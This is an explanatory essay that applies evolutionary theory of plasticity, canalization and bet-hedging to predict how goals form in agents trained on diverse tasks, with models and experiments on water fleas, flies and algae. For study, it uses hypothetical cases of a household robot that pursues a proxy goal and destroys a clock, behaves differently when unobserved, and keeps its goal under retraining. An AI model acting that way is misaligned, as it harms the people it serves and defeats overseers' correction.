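# What the biology of fluctuating environments predicts about the goals of agents trained on diverse tasks

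## What is being compared, and what counts as a stable goal?

Organisms seldom live in constant environments. Seasons change, predators come and go, and food runs out. Some lineages evolve traits that vary with conditions, others evolve traits that stay the same regardless, and a few hedge by producing a mixture of traits. Biologists have studied these outcomes since the early twentieth century and now have mathematical theory and experiments on when to expect each one.

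AI developers do something similar when they train an agent, a program that chooses actions, on many different tasks or in many different surroundings, partly in the hope that what it learns will carry over to new ones. The trait of interest here is the agent's goal, so the biologist's question becomes whether varied experience produces a fixed goal or one that shifts with the situation. The claim to test is that the structure of the variation matters more than its amount. Structure here means what stays constant, what signals a change, and how often the agent meets a case in which two possible goals call for different actions.

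### A water flea and a fruit fly

An organism's genotype is its inherited genetic makeup. A trait is any feature the organism shows, such as the length of a spine. Selection occurs when organisms with certain heritable traits leave more offspring than others, so the genes behind those traits become more common. A genotype produces traits through development, which responds to the surroundings, so the same genotype can produce different traits in different environments.

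Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* show this well, because they can reproduce by cloning, which lets an experimenter raise genetically identical animals in different conditions. In *Inducible Defenses in Multipredator Environments*, Laforsch and Tollrian (2004) raised one clone of *Daphnia cucullata* in beakers, some of which held live predators in a mesh cage that kept them away from the fleas but let their chemical traces through. After three to five weeks, they measured the pointed helmet on each animal's head. Among animals 600 to 800 micrometres long, the helmet averaged 14% of body length in beakers without predators and 30% in beakers with larvae of the phantom midge. The longer helmet helped protect animals of this size from midge larvae, which ate the flea in 63% of attacks on the plain form and 32% of attacks on the helmeted form. The smallest animals got no measurable protection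 from the midge.

Phenotypic plasticity is this ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. The function that gives a genotype's trait for each environment is its reaction norm, a term that Richard Woltereck coined in 1909 from his own work on *Daphnia*, according to the history in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity in nematode feeding structures*. In the simplest case it is a straight line,

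$$z = a + bE,$$

where $z$ is the trait, $E$ the state of the environment, $a$ the trait when $E = 0$, and $b$ the slope, which measures plasticity. Let $E$ be 0 without the midge and 1 with it, and the clone above has $a = 14.3$ and $b = 15.5$, in percent of body length. Real reaction norms have more than two points. Many species scale their defences to the concentration of the predator's chemicals, as *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala* notes, and save the cost of the defence when they do not need it. Whether such flexibility pays depends on how the environment changes and how well the cue predicts it.

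At the other end of the scale, the slope is close to zero. Canalization is the evolved tendency of a trait to develop the same way despite environmental or genetic disturbance. The British biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the idea in the 1940s, and his best-known experiment shows how a trait that depends on a cue can come to develop without it.

Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, started with a wild strain of fruit fly whose wings always had a complete crossvein, a short vein that joins two long ones. After he heated the pupae to 40 °C for four hours, about 34% of the flies emerged with the crossvein broken or missing. In one line he bred only from these "crossveinless" flies, and by the twentieth generation 97% of heated pupae became crossveinless, though part of the early rise coincided with better timing of the heat shock. He also left some pupae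 from each generation of this line unheated. These developed into flies with normal wings until generation 14, when a few were crossveinless. By breeding from such flies, he built four lines in which 67 to 95% were crossveinless at an ordinary 25 °C. Waddington called this process genetic assimilation. In it, a trait first triggered by an environmental cue comes to appear without the cue.

Waddington reasoned that the strain already carried the relevant gene variants, and that canalized development had hidden their effects until the heat shock exposed them to selection. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated his design with extra wing veins instead of missing ones, and their genomic analysis supports his explanation that assimilation came from selection on existing variants. Assimilation was less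 reliable than the textbook account suggests. A mixed population and one of four inbred lines assimilated the trait, a second inbred line never did, and the other two died out under repeated heating. The shock helped but was not required in these populations, since extra veins also evolved in flies that the team selected without it.

### The trained agent

The example from here on is a household robot that learns to tidy. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. A neural network computes the policy using adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as an evening in one home. The trainer scores each episode with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The training distribution is the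 range of homes the robot practises in and how often each kind appears.

A network's context is everything it receives during an episode, such as camera images, spoken requests and a record of what has happened so far. For a language model, the context is mainly the prompt, the text a user supplies. Training stores what the network learns in its parameters, which is called in-weights learning. The network can also adjust to information in the current input or episode without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

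*$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) tested a robot model in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, laundry in the basket and items in drawers, often over two to five minutes and several stages. These tests show that the model can work competently in a new home, but they don't show which objective it is pursuing, because many different objectives would lead a robot to put dishes in the sink in an ordinary kitchen.

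### What the word "goal" commits one to

"Goal" here means the objective that best predicts an agent's behaviour across situations. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned it into a calculation. They pick a candidate utility function $U$, a score for outcomes, and model an agent that pursues $U$ with adjustable competence $\beta$. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$ the model is

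$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big).$$

They then choose the $\beta$ that best predicts what the real agent does, and measure how far this beats a random guess among the $n$ available actions:

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and $U$ is $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ otherwise, the best fit is $\beta = \log 2$. The average log-probability is $-0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

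The score applies only to the situations in which someone measured it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well on one distribution just because it correlates with the true goal. This is why the definition includes the words "across situations". The better candidate is the goal that still predicts behaviour when circumstances change.

Even so, this is a weaker claim than saying that the network represents the goal internally and uses that representation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show how much behaviour can leave undetermined. They imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects perfectly. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything observed in training. The system then has to treat patients who are taking another drug that holds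 their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, the expected benefit is 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. Under the other, it is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. An observer cannot tell in advance which treatment the system will choose, even though its objective is the same under both models and only its beliefs differ.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Behaviour alone does not show whether this reflects a second objective or a mistake. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that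 read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map with the positions of the agent and the target. This is good evidence that the model represents where the target is, but much weaker evidence that anything inside it works as an objective.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt both methods. A mouse running through a maze could be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each description fits the same run. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They are right that no single level of description is the correct one. But their objection matters less if we name the candidate objectives and the range of situations beforehand, because we can then test which candidate predicts better.

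Whether a goal counts as stable depends on how specifically we describe it. The robot's objective differs between a home with a rack and a home with a cupboard if we describe it as "put shoes on the rack", but it is the same in both if we describe it as "put things where the residents keep them". Similarly, *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biological systems, describes plasticity as a change in one trait that maintains a higher-level trait such as fitness. For example, the flea's helmet grows, which maintains its chance of surviving. So flexible behaviour is not by itself evidence of an unstable goal.

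### How evolution lines up with training

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) liken a transformer's fixed weights to a fixed genotype, its prompt to an environmental cue, and its training to evolution over generations. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The comparison can be extended to an agent that acts, as follows.

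| Evolution | Training | The tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | The same parameters in every home |
| Generation | Weight update | One adjustment after a batch of evenings |
| Lifetime | Episode or prompt | One evening in one home |
| Cue | Observation or instruction | A shoe rack by the door; a request to leave the desk alone |
| Trait | Behaviour | Where the shoes end up |
| Reaction norm | Behaviour as a function of context, with weights fixed | Shoes on the rack here, in the cupboard there |

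The counterpart of genetic assimilation is behaviour that at first depends on something in the context but appears without it after more training.

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes three nested scales of learning in nature: evolution across generations, learning over a lifetime, and quick adaptation within one task. Each slower scale makes the next faster one more efficient. One could match weight updates to lifetime learning instead of evolution, since animals also learn slowly over their lives. Matching them to evolution has the advantage that weights persist from one episode to the next, as genes persist from one life to the next, while what the robot learns in a single evening is lost unless training stores it.

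The comparison is loose in two respects. First, training usually adjusts a single network, so there is no population of competing variants and nothing like the hidden variation in Waddington's flies. Second, the trainer chooses the environments and the reward, much as Waddington chose to breed for a missing vein, a choice he himself called arbitrary. Ku and colleagues therefore claim that the two processes are similar in function, not in mechanism.

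### Three senses of stability

Let $G(w, c)$ be the objective that best predicts the behaviour of an agent with weights $w$ in context $c$. People who call an agent's goal "stable" or "robust" may mean any of three properties.

(a) *The goal is the same in every context.* With $w$ fixed, $G(w, c)$ does not vary with $c$. If the goal is treated as a trait, this corresponds to canalization, with a flat reaction norm. A robot lacks this kind of stability if it tidies properly while a resident is in the room but stuffs everything into the nearest drawer when the room is empty. Its weights are the same in both cases, but its goal changes with what it observes. The correspondence is only partial, because canalization also covers insensitivity to mutation, which is closer to sense (c).

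(b) *The intended goal in new situations.* Here $G(w, c)$ equals the objective the trainer had in mind, even for contexts outside the training distribution. Suppose the trainer scored photographs of the rooms at the end of each evening. In nearly all the training homes, whatever lay on a table was clutter, so "clear every surface" earned almost the same reward as "tidy up". "Clear every surface" is a proxy goal, one that does nearly as well as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. In a clock repairer's home, the robot sweeps a half-assembled clock mechanism into a box. It would do the same in any home, so its goal is perfectly stable in sense (a). Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a proxy goal where it differs from the intended one.

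The biological counterpart is generalization to new environments, which may fail because selection acts only on the parts of a reaction norm that the environment exposes, and the rest can drift. *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* traces this point to work from 1938. In one of Waddington's later fly lines, for example, 19% of flies were crossveinless at 25 °C and 91% at 18 °C. He thought it odd that a trait first induced by heat was more common at the lower temperature.

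(c) *Resistance to further training.* More training changes the weights from $w$ to $w'$ but leaves the objective unchanged, so $G(w', c) = G(w, c)$. The biological counterpart is low evolvability. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* lists several rival definitions of evolvability, from the variation a population holds now to the adaptive variation it could produce. Here it means a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable change when selection changes.

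A trait can be steady across environments and still change quickly under selection. Waddington's founding strain had no crossveinless flies at 18 °C or at 25 °C, yet about twenty generations of breeding made the condition the norm in some lines. The robot could likewise be stable in senses (a) and (b) but not in (c). Suppose it tidies as intended in every home, including new ones, and its owner then trains it for a month in a warehouse where reward depends on items moved per hour. Back in the home, it carries objects from room to room as fast as it can.

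A network can also fail to change because it has lost most of its ability to learn. Machine-learning papers often call this ability "plasticity", but biologists use that word for one genotype producing many traits, so this report calls it trainability. A robot with high trainability might master its work in the warehouse and still tidy as it did before when it returned.

Resistance to retraining is welcome only if the goal is the right one. When the surface-clearing robot's makers notice the ruined clock, they train it further, with penalties for touching a repairer's bench. If its goal is stable in sense (c), the robot learns to spare clock parts but still clears away a half-finished jigsaw in the next home.

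## When does a changing environment favour flexible traits over fixed ones?

The helmet of *Daphnia* depends on a cue, but the crossveinless wings of Waddington's final fly lines no longer did. In 1993, Sergey Gavrilets and Samuel Scheiner published a model that predicts when a trait should be flexible and when it should be fixed. The model treats the cue that shapes a trait and the conditions that later determine how well the trait works as separate quantities, because an organism usually has to develop the trait before it encounters those conditions.

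### The best slope

A young water flea picks up a chemical trace and starts to grow a helmet. Days later it either meets midge larvae or doesn't. Let $C$ be the cue and $E$ the state of the environment when selection acts, both measured as deviations from their averages. Suppose that each has variance $V$ and that the correlation between them is $r$, which serves as the measure of cue reliability. The trait $z$ and the best possible trait $\theta$ are

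$$z = a + bC, \qquad \theta = BE,$$

where $B$ is the amount by which the best trait changes when the environment changes by one unit. Assume that fitness falls with the square of the mismatch between $z$ and $\theta$. Assume also that a steeper slope carries a cost, $cb^2$, since an organism that responds to cues needs the equipment to do so. The average loss is then

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(a + bC - BE)^2\big] + cb^2 = a^2 + b^2V - 2bBrV + B^2V + cb^2.$$

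The best intercept is $a = 0$, which is the best trait in the average environment. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $2bV - 2BrV + 2cb = 0$, so the best slope is

$$b^* = \frac{BrV}{V + c}.$$

King and Hadfield (2019), in *The evolution of phenotypic plasticity when environments fluctuate in time and space*, derive this formula as a special case of a larger model. In their version, $c$ is the strength of selection against the slope itself, divided by the strength of selection against mismatched traits. The table gives the best slope for four environments when $B = 1$ and $c = 1$.

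| Environment | $V$ | $r$ | Best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, good cue | 4 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Varied, poor cue | 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Extremely varied, poor cue | 100 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Nearly constant, good cue | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

Plasticity disappears when either $r$ or $V$ is near 0. If $r$ is near 0, the cue barely predicts what is coming, so a response to it would be wrong about as often as right. If $V$ is near 0, the environment hardly changes, and the organism would spend resources maintaining an ability it doesn't use. Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020) describe both cases in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, before testing the effect of predictability on algae. A fixed trait fits well in the constant environment but is often wrong in the unpredictable one, where the organism can do nothing about it.

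The formula also shows that the amount of variation can matter less than its structure. If plasticity costs nothing, $V$ cancels and the best slope is $Br$ for any amount of variation above zero. If plasticity has a cost, more variation raises the slope, but never above $Br$. In the table, multiplying the variance by 25 while the cue stays poor raises the slope from 0.16 to 0.20, whereas improving the cue raises it to 0.72.

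Even when plasticity carries no fitness penalty, the best slope leaves a mismatch variance of $B^2V(1 - r^2)$. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the mismatch variance by only a quarter, while a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

An accurately sensed cue can still be unreliable, because the environment may change before selection acts on the trait. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity* defines the environmental part of reliability as the correlation between conditions when the trait is set and conditions when selection acts. In *Genetic evolution, plasticity and bet-hedging as adaptive responses*, Tufto (2015) models an environment whose correlation across one generation is $\alpha$. If the trait is set a fraction $\tau$ of a generation before selection, even a perfectly sensed cue has a reliability of only $\alpha^\tau$, which is 0.75 when $\alpha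 = 0.7$ and $\tau = 0.8$.

### Slow change and inherited information

A lineage can also follow a changing environment without any plasticity, because selection shifts the intercept $a$ from one generation to the next. King and Hadfield measure how well it can do so with a number between 0 and 1,

$$g = \frac{\alpha G\gamma}{\alpha G\gamma + (1 - \alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the correlation between the environments of parents and offspring, $G$ is the genetic variance in the intercept, and $\gamma$ is the strength of selection towards the best trait. When the environment varies only over time, the best slope becomes

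$$b^* = \frac{Br(1 - g)V}{(1 - g)V + c}.$$

Now only the variation that genes cannot track favours plasticity. With the values in the first row of the table and $G\gamma = 0.1$, the best slope is 0.72 if parents' and offspring's environments are unrelated, 0.52 if their correlation is 0.95, and 0.24 if it is 0.99. So a lineage in a slowly changing environment may evolve rather inflexible individuals even if its cue is good and its environment varies widely in the long run. This happens only if plasticity itself reduces fitness, because when $c = 0$ the best slope is $Br$ however well the genes track the environment.

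One way to understand this result is to treat inherited traits as a cue to the environment. Selection tends to leave genotypes that suit the conditions their ancestors met. If those conditions persist, the genotype is a good predictor of current conditions before the individual has sensed anything. Parents may also pass on information by other means. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* models how such effects evolve through epigenetic changes, which can alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence.

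The same cue can predict different conditions over time than it does across space. Suppose that warmer springs bring more food from year to year at any one site, but that warmer sites have less food than cooler ones. A genotype with one slope cannot suit both patterns. In King and Hadfield's general formula, the slope is an average of the two relationships, each weighted by the amount of variation that genes cannot follow. If populations mostly stay put, they can adapt genetically to their own sites, so the slope evolves to suit the changes between years. The plastic response then goes in the wrong direction across sites, and genetic differences between the populations make up for it. An experimenter who looked only at differences between sites might mistake this response for a failure of adaptation, although it is the best slope available.

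### Growth over many generations

The calculation so far minimises an average loss, but lineages grow by multiplication, so one terrible generation can undo several good ones. If $w_t$ is the average number of offspring per individual in generation $t$, a lineage that starts with $N_0$ members has $N_T = N_0\, w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T$ after $T$ generations, and its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{N_T}{N_0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln w_t.$$

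In the long run, the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of fitness outgrows the rest.

For example, an environment might be wet or dry with equal probability in each generation, and an individual might leave 2 offspring if its trait matches the environment and 0.5 if it doesn't. A lineage fixed on the wet trait averages 1.25 offspring per individual, but it doesn't grow in the long run because halving in a dry generation cancels doubling in a wet one. Its long-run growth rate is $\tfrac12\ln 2 + \tfrac12\ln 0.5 = 0$.

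Now suppose a genotype gives a random half of its members the wet trait and the other half the dry trait, a strategy called bet-hedging. Half of its members are mismatched in every generation, but the genotype always averages 1.25 offspring per member, so it grows at $\ln 1.25 = 0.223$ per generation.

A plastic genotype follows a cue instead. Suppose the cue is right with probability $q$ and every individual sees the same cue, so they are all right or all wrong together. The growth rate is

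$$q\ln 2 + (1 - q)\ln 0.5 = (2q - 1)\ln 2.$$

| Strategy | Growth rate per generation |
|---|---|
| Fixed trait | 0 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.223 |
| Plastic, cue 90% accurate | 0.555 |
| Plastic, cue 60% accurate | 0.139 |

Plasticity does better than the mixture only when the cue is right more than about 66% of the time. Following a cue that is right more often than not can therefore be worse than ignoring it and hedging.

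A genotype can also combine plasticity with hedging. If a cue is 60% accurate, the best genotype gives two thirds of its members the trait the cue indicates and one third the opposite trait. The lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 when the cue is right and stays the same size when it is wrong, so its long-run growth rate is $0.6\ln 1.5 = 0.243$. This is higher than the rate for either the pure mixture or the fully plastic type. Following the cue every time is best only when the cue is at least 80% accurate. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* describes the same idea in microbes, where responding to an unreliable signal with a certain probability can outcompete switching at random.

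The assumption that everyone sees the same cue makes a large difference. If each individual reads its own cue and errors are independent, there are always some members who are right, and a 60% accurate cue yields $\ln 1.4 = 0.336$. Tufto notes that differences between individuals' cues can act as a hedge, because they spread a lineage across several traits without a separate mechanism for randomness.

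The frequency of each environment also matters. If 95% of generations are wet, the fixed wet type grows at $0.95\ln 2 + 0.05\ln 0.5 = 0.624$ and beats the plastic type with the 90% accurate cue, which still grows at 0.555. The cue correctly indicates "dry" in 4.5% of all generations (90% of the dry ones) and wrongly indicates it in 9.5% (10% of the wet ones). By Bayes' rule, a generation is therefore only 32% likely to be dry when the cue indicates "dry", so the wet trait is still the better choice. With these payoffs, a cue is worth following only if it is right more often than the more common environment occurs. Hedging does not help here either, because a mixture of the two traits beats the better fixed trait only if neither environment occurs more than 80% of the time.

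Biologists have proposed many natural examples of hedging. Tufto mentions desert plants, whose seeds germinate at random times, so some are likely to come up in a good year. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* lists others, including bacterial persistence, in which a few cells survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. An apparently random mixture of traits may reflect a long history of selection. *Adaptive noise* points out that a genotype switching between traits at suitable rates has in effect encoded how often its ancestors met each environment.

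### A compromise or a mixture

When only two traits are possible, a genotype can hedge only by producing some individuals with each, which biologists call diversifying bet-hedging. When a trait varies continuously, as coat thickness does, a genotype can also hedge by producing a medium value that is never ideal but never disastrous. Biologists call this conservative bet-hedging.

Tufto builds on a condition that James Bull published in 1987 for when the mixture is better. Suppose fitness falls off around the best trait as a bell curve of width $\omega$. Let $D$ be the variance of the best trait around the lineage's average trait, and let $P$ be the variance among the lineage's own members. The growth rate, apart from a constant, is

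$$-\tfrac12\ln(\omega^2 + P) - \frac{D}{2(\omega^2 + P)}.$$

This is greatest at $P = D - \omega^2$ if that number is positive, and at $P = 0$ otherwise. So a lineage should diversify only if the best trait varies widely compared with the range of traits that do tolerably well. If $\omega^2 = 1$ and $D = 0.5$, every member should have the same medium trait. If $D = 3$, the members' traits should have a variance of 2. Near the top of the bell curve, a small deviation in either direction does harm, but far out on the tail, a deviation towards the peak helps more than an equal deviation away from it hurts, so variety helps on average.

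A reliable enough cue can remove the advantage of a mixture. If plasticity does not itself reduce fitness, it leaves a mismatch variance of $D(1 - r^2)$, where $r$ is the cue's reliability. With $D = 3$ and $r = 0.9$, the remaining variance is 0.57, which is too low for diversifying to be advantageous, since the threshold is 1.

### How fast the environment changes

A cue's usefulness depends partly on how long the conditions it indicates will last. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises David Stephens's 1991 argument that learning helps with conditions that change between generations but are regular within one. If conditions stay the same between generations, animals can inherit the right behaviour without having to learn it. If conditions are irregular within a lifetime, what an animal learned earlier does not help it later.

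Simulated agents follow much the same pattern. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) evolved small networks that had to predict the value of food from its ingredients. The ingredients' values switched between two sets at random times. Each agent started with its weights at the average of the two sets. A genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the best performers, tuned how far the weights moved after each piece of food. The weight changes lasted only for the agent's lifetime, so they correspond to learning within an episode.

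When switches were very rare, the evolved learning rate was low, and agents settled slowly and accurately on the current values. The rate rose as switches became more common, peaked, and then fell towards zero when switches came too fast for agents to follow. It also rose with the difference between the two sets of values and fell as the reward became noisier. For some combinations of similar sets and noisy rewards, the agents evolved to learn almost nothing and stayed at the average, a form of conservative hedging that evolved even though they were able to learn.

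Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, varied both the timescale and the predictability of environmental change in a simulation. The simulated animals live for five time steps and need the right amount of insulation for the temperature. Each genotype could evolve a fixed trait, a response to a cue early in life, a response throughout life, or a random choice between two reaction norms. In a constant environment, the animals evolved fixed insulation suited to that environment. With random temperatures and no useful cue, they evolved fixed insulation suited to the average. With a perfect cue, their insulation followed the temperature. The pattern was the same when temperatures followed a regular cycle, with plasticity evolving only when the animals had a cue to anticipate the changes. Botero and colleagues conclude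 that the way an environment varies matters less than how well individuals can anticipate it.

They then ran 100 simulations for each of many combinations of predictability and timescale, each over 50,000 generations, and almost every combination led consistently to one strategy. When change was fast and predictable, animals adjusted their insulation throughout life. When it was predictable but slower, they adjusted once, during development, which avoided the loss of fitness from repeated changes. When change was unpredictable and fast enough for each animal to live through the whole range of temperatures, populations evolved a single, average level of insulation. When it was unpredictable and a cycle took about three generations, each animal met only part of the range, and genotypes evolved that produced a mixture of lightly and heavily insulated offspring. Slow, unpredictable change led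 to adaptive tracking, in which mutation and selection shifted average insulation over generations, usually with some delay. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* found a similar boundary, with plasticity evolving consistently if predictability was at least 0.3 and a cycle took fewer than 100 generations.

These results apply to organisms that set their traits almost instantly. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, model organisms that build traits step by step. Such an organism may benefit from undoing its earlier development even if the environment never changes, because its first few cues may have misled it.

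In Botero and colleagues' map, sharp boundaries separate the environments that favour different strategies. In a second set of simulations, populations could die out, and an animal perfectly matched to its environment left 2.2 offspring on average. Populations often survived quite large changes in timescale or predictability if the same strategy remained the best. They were much more likely to go extinct when a different strategy became the best, sometimes even when the new environment was more predictable and in itself easier to live in. A new strategy needed changes in several genes together, and the population was shrinking while they accumulated. A network in training cannot go extinct, but it may also adjust less easily when a cue is removed or becomes reliable for the first time than after an equally large change that leaves the cue's role the same.

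Rare changes can favour random switching even over a perfect sensor. Imagine microbes in two environments that alternate, each lasting a time $\tau$ on average, where the matched type grows faster than the mismatched type by $\Delta$. Cells that switch type at random at a rate $H$ lose about $H\tau$ in growth during each period, because some of them leave the matched type. When the environment changes, the few cells that are already of the other type have to take over, and this delay costs about $\ln(\Delta/2H)$. The total is lowest at $H = 1/\tau$, when the cells switch as often as the environment does. A lineage with sensors avoids most of the delay but pays for their upkeep, $s$, all the time. If sensing cells switch to the right type at a rate $m$, sensors are worth having only if

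$$s < \frac{1 + \ln(\Delta\tau/2) - \ln(1 + \Delta/m)}{\tau}.$$

With $\Delta = m = 1$, sensing is worthwhile only if its upkeep is at most 0.19 when each environment lasts 10 units of time, 0.042 when it lasts 100, and 0.0065 when it lasts 1,000. The limit falls because sensing brings a gain only once per change, while its upkeep continues throughout. If there are many possible environments and the next one is hard to guess, random switching does worse and sensors are worth more.

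### What does plasticity cost?

Several of these predictions hold only if plasticity is costly. In a much-cited 1998 paper, Thomas DeWitt, Andrew Sih and David Wilson discussed the costs and limits of plasticity. An organism may have to maintain sensory and developmental machinery even when it isn't using it, and may use more resources each time it produces a new version of a trait. DeWitt and colleagues also suggested that plastic genotypes might develop less precisely, so that their traits vary more around the target. Limits, such as unreliable information and the delay between cue and selection, restrict the benefit of plasticity even when it has no costs.

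Flexibility can also reduce fitness indirectly, without any special machinery. If individuals in the same population experience slightly different cues, a steep slope turns those small differences into large differences in the trait, which moves some individuals further from the single value that selection favours. King and Hadfield expect this effect to be small in general.

Direct costs might be larger, but King and Hadfield call the evidence for them "not compelling", and Scheiner et al. (2019) say that biologists need more data on their extent. If costs are usually small, unreliable cues are a better explanation for why plasticity isn't more common, and *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII* points to such cues as a key constraint. Low costs also weaken the prediction about constant environments. When $c = 0$ and $V = 0$, every slope does equally well, so selection doesn't remove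 an old response to a cue.

### Predictions for trained agents

In the earlier comparison, the agent's weights correspond to the genotype, an episode to a lifetime, and the agent's goal to the trait. The environment is whatever determines which objective earns reward, and the cue is anything the agent can observe that indicates which objective that is.

The case for bet-hedging doesn't automatically carry over to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on rewards. Bet-hedging is favoured because a lineage's growth multiplies across generations, whereas reinforcement learning usually maximises the *average* reward. In the wet-and-dry example, the fixed type and the mixture both average 1.25 offspring, so training on the average would not favour the mixture. If one environment were even slightly more common, it would favour the trait suited to that environment. The logarithm that describes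 lineage growth also appears in the first stage of training a language model, which scores the model on the log-probability it gives to the next piece of text. If a context has two possible continuations that occur 70% and 30% of the time, the model scores best by giving them exactly those probabilities. Hedging by mixture is therefore more likely to result from this stage than from later training on rewards.

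With this adjustment, the theory makes five predictions.

1. *Objectives that stay constant across training become fixed.* If every home rewards the tidying robot for putting things where the residents keep them, it gains nothing by pursuing a different objective in some of them. The prediction is firmer if training penalises needless dependence on context, as a cost of plasticity would. Without such a penalty, the robot may keep an accidental response to some feature of its surroundings that never affected its reward.

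2. *Objectives that vary with a reliable cue become conditional on that cue.* Suppose the trainer rewards the robot for leaving toys on the floor when a child is in the room and for putting them away otherwise. The robot should learn to do both and to switch between them, and adding more homes would strengthen the habit if the cue stayed reliable. If the child's presence means something different in a new home, the robot will still respond to it in the old way.

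3. *Objectives that vary without a cue yield a compromise or a mixture.* Suppose residents differ in how many toys they like left out, and nothing in the room reveals their preference. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the robot does best by leaving out the average number, which may suit nobody. If the choice is between two cupboards, training on average reward favours the more popular one, while training on log-probabilities favours choosing each as often as residents do.

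4. *Conditions that training rarely includes shape behaviour weakly.* Each condition contributes to the average in proportion to its frequency, so an objective that matters in 5% of episodes has to compete with whatever works in the other 95%. As in the example with 95% wet generations, the robot may do best to ignore a fairly accurate sign that it has met the rare case.

5. *The timescale of change affects where the agent stores its objective.* If the rewarded objective drifts slowly over the course of training, the weights can follow it, and the agent ends up with something close to the latest version. If the objective differs from one episode to the next but stays the same within each, the agent gains by working it out from the context. If it changes faster than the agent can detect, the agent does best with one policy that does tolerably well on average.

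## What did algae, flies and bacteria evolve under controlled fluctuations?

Theory predicts that plasticity depends on how well present conditions indicate later ones. This is hard to test in nature because comparisons between living species rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*). A few laboratories have instead chosen a sequence of environments and let short-lived organisms evolve in it.

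### Algae in unpredictable salt water

The cleanest test used *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga that lives in salt lakes. It has no rigid cell wall, so it swells or shrinks within minutes when the salinity changes. Over the following days it adjusts its contents, for example by making glycerol. Leung and colleagues kept 32 populations for about 500 generations, and twice a week a robot moved a sample of each into fresh medium with a new salinity. In every population the salinity varied at random around the same average, 2.4 moles of salt per litre (M), with the same standard deviation, 1 M. The treatments differed only in how each salinity was related to the one before:

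$$E_{t+1} - \mu = \rho\,(E_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $E_t$ is the salinity after transfer $t$, $\mu$ is the average salinity, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\rho$ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one salinity and the next.

Leung and colleagues measured predictability by $\rho^2$, the share of the variance in the next salinity that the present one explains. The sign of the correlation $\rho$ doesn't affect predictability, because if high salinity tends to come before low, the present value narrows down the next just as well as if high tended to come before high. The sign does affect how far the salinity jumps, since the average squared change is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The table gives the typical jump (the square root of that average) for the four treatments.

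| Autocorrelation $\rho$ | Predictability $\rho^2$ | Typical jump |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.73 M |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 M |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 M |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 M |

To measure plasticity, the team first kept all the lines at 2.4 M salt for ten days so that they started in a similar condition. They then moved cells from each line to 0.8 M and to 4.0 M, near the two ends of the range the lines had lived through, and tracked them for ten more days. A flow cytometer, which passes cells through a laser beam one at a time, recorded signals of their size, internal complexity and chlorophyll. A line's plasticity was the distance between its average cells at low and high salt. Populations grown from single cells, which had no genetic variation for selection to act on during the assay, gave the same pattern.

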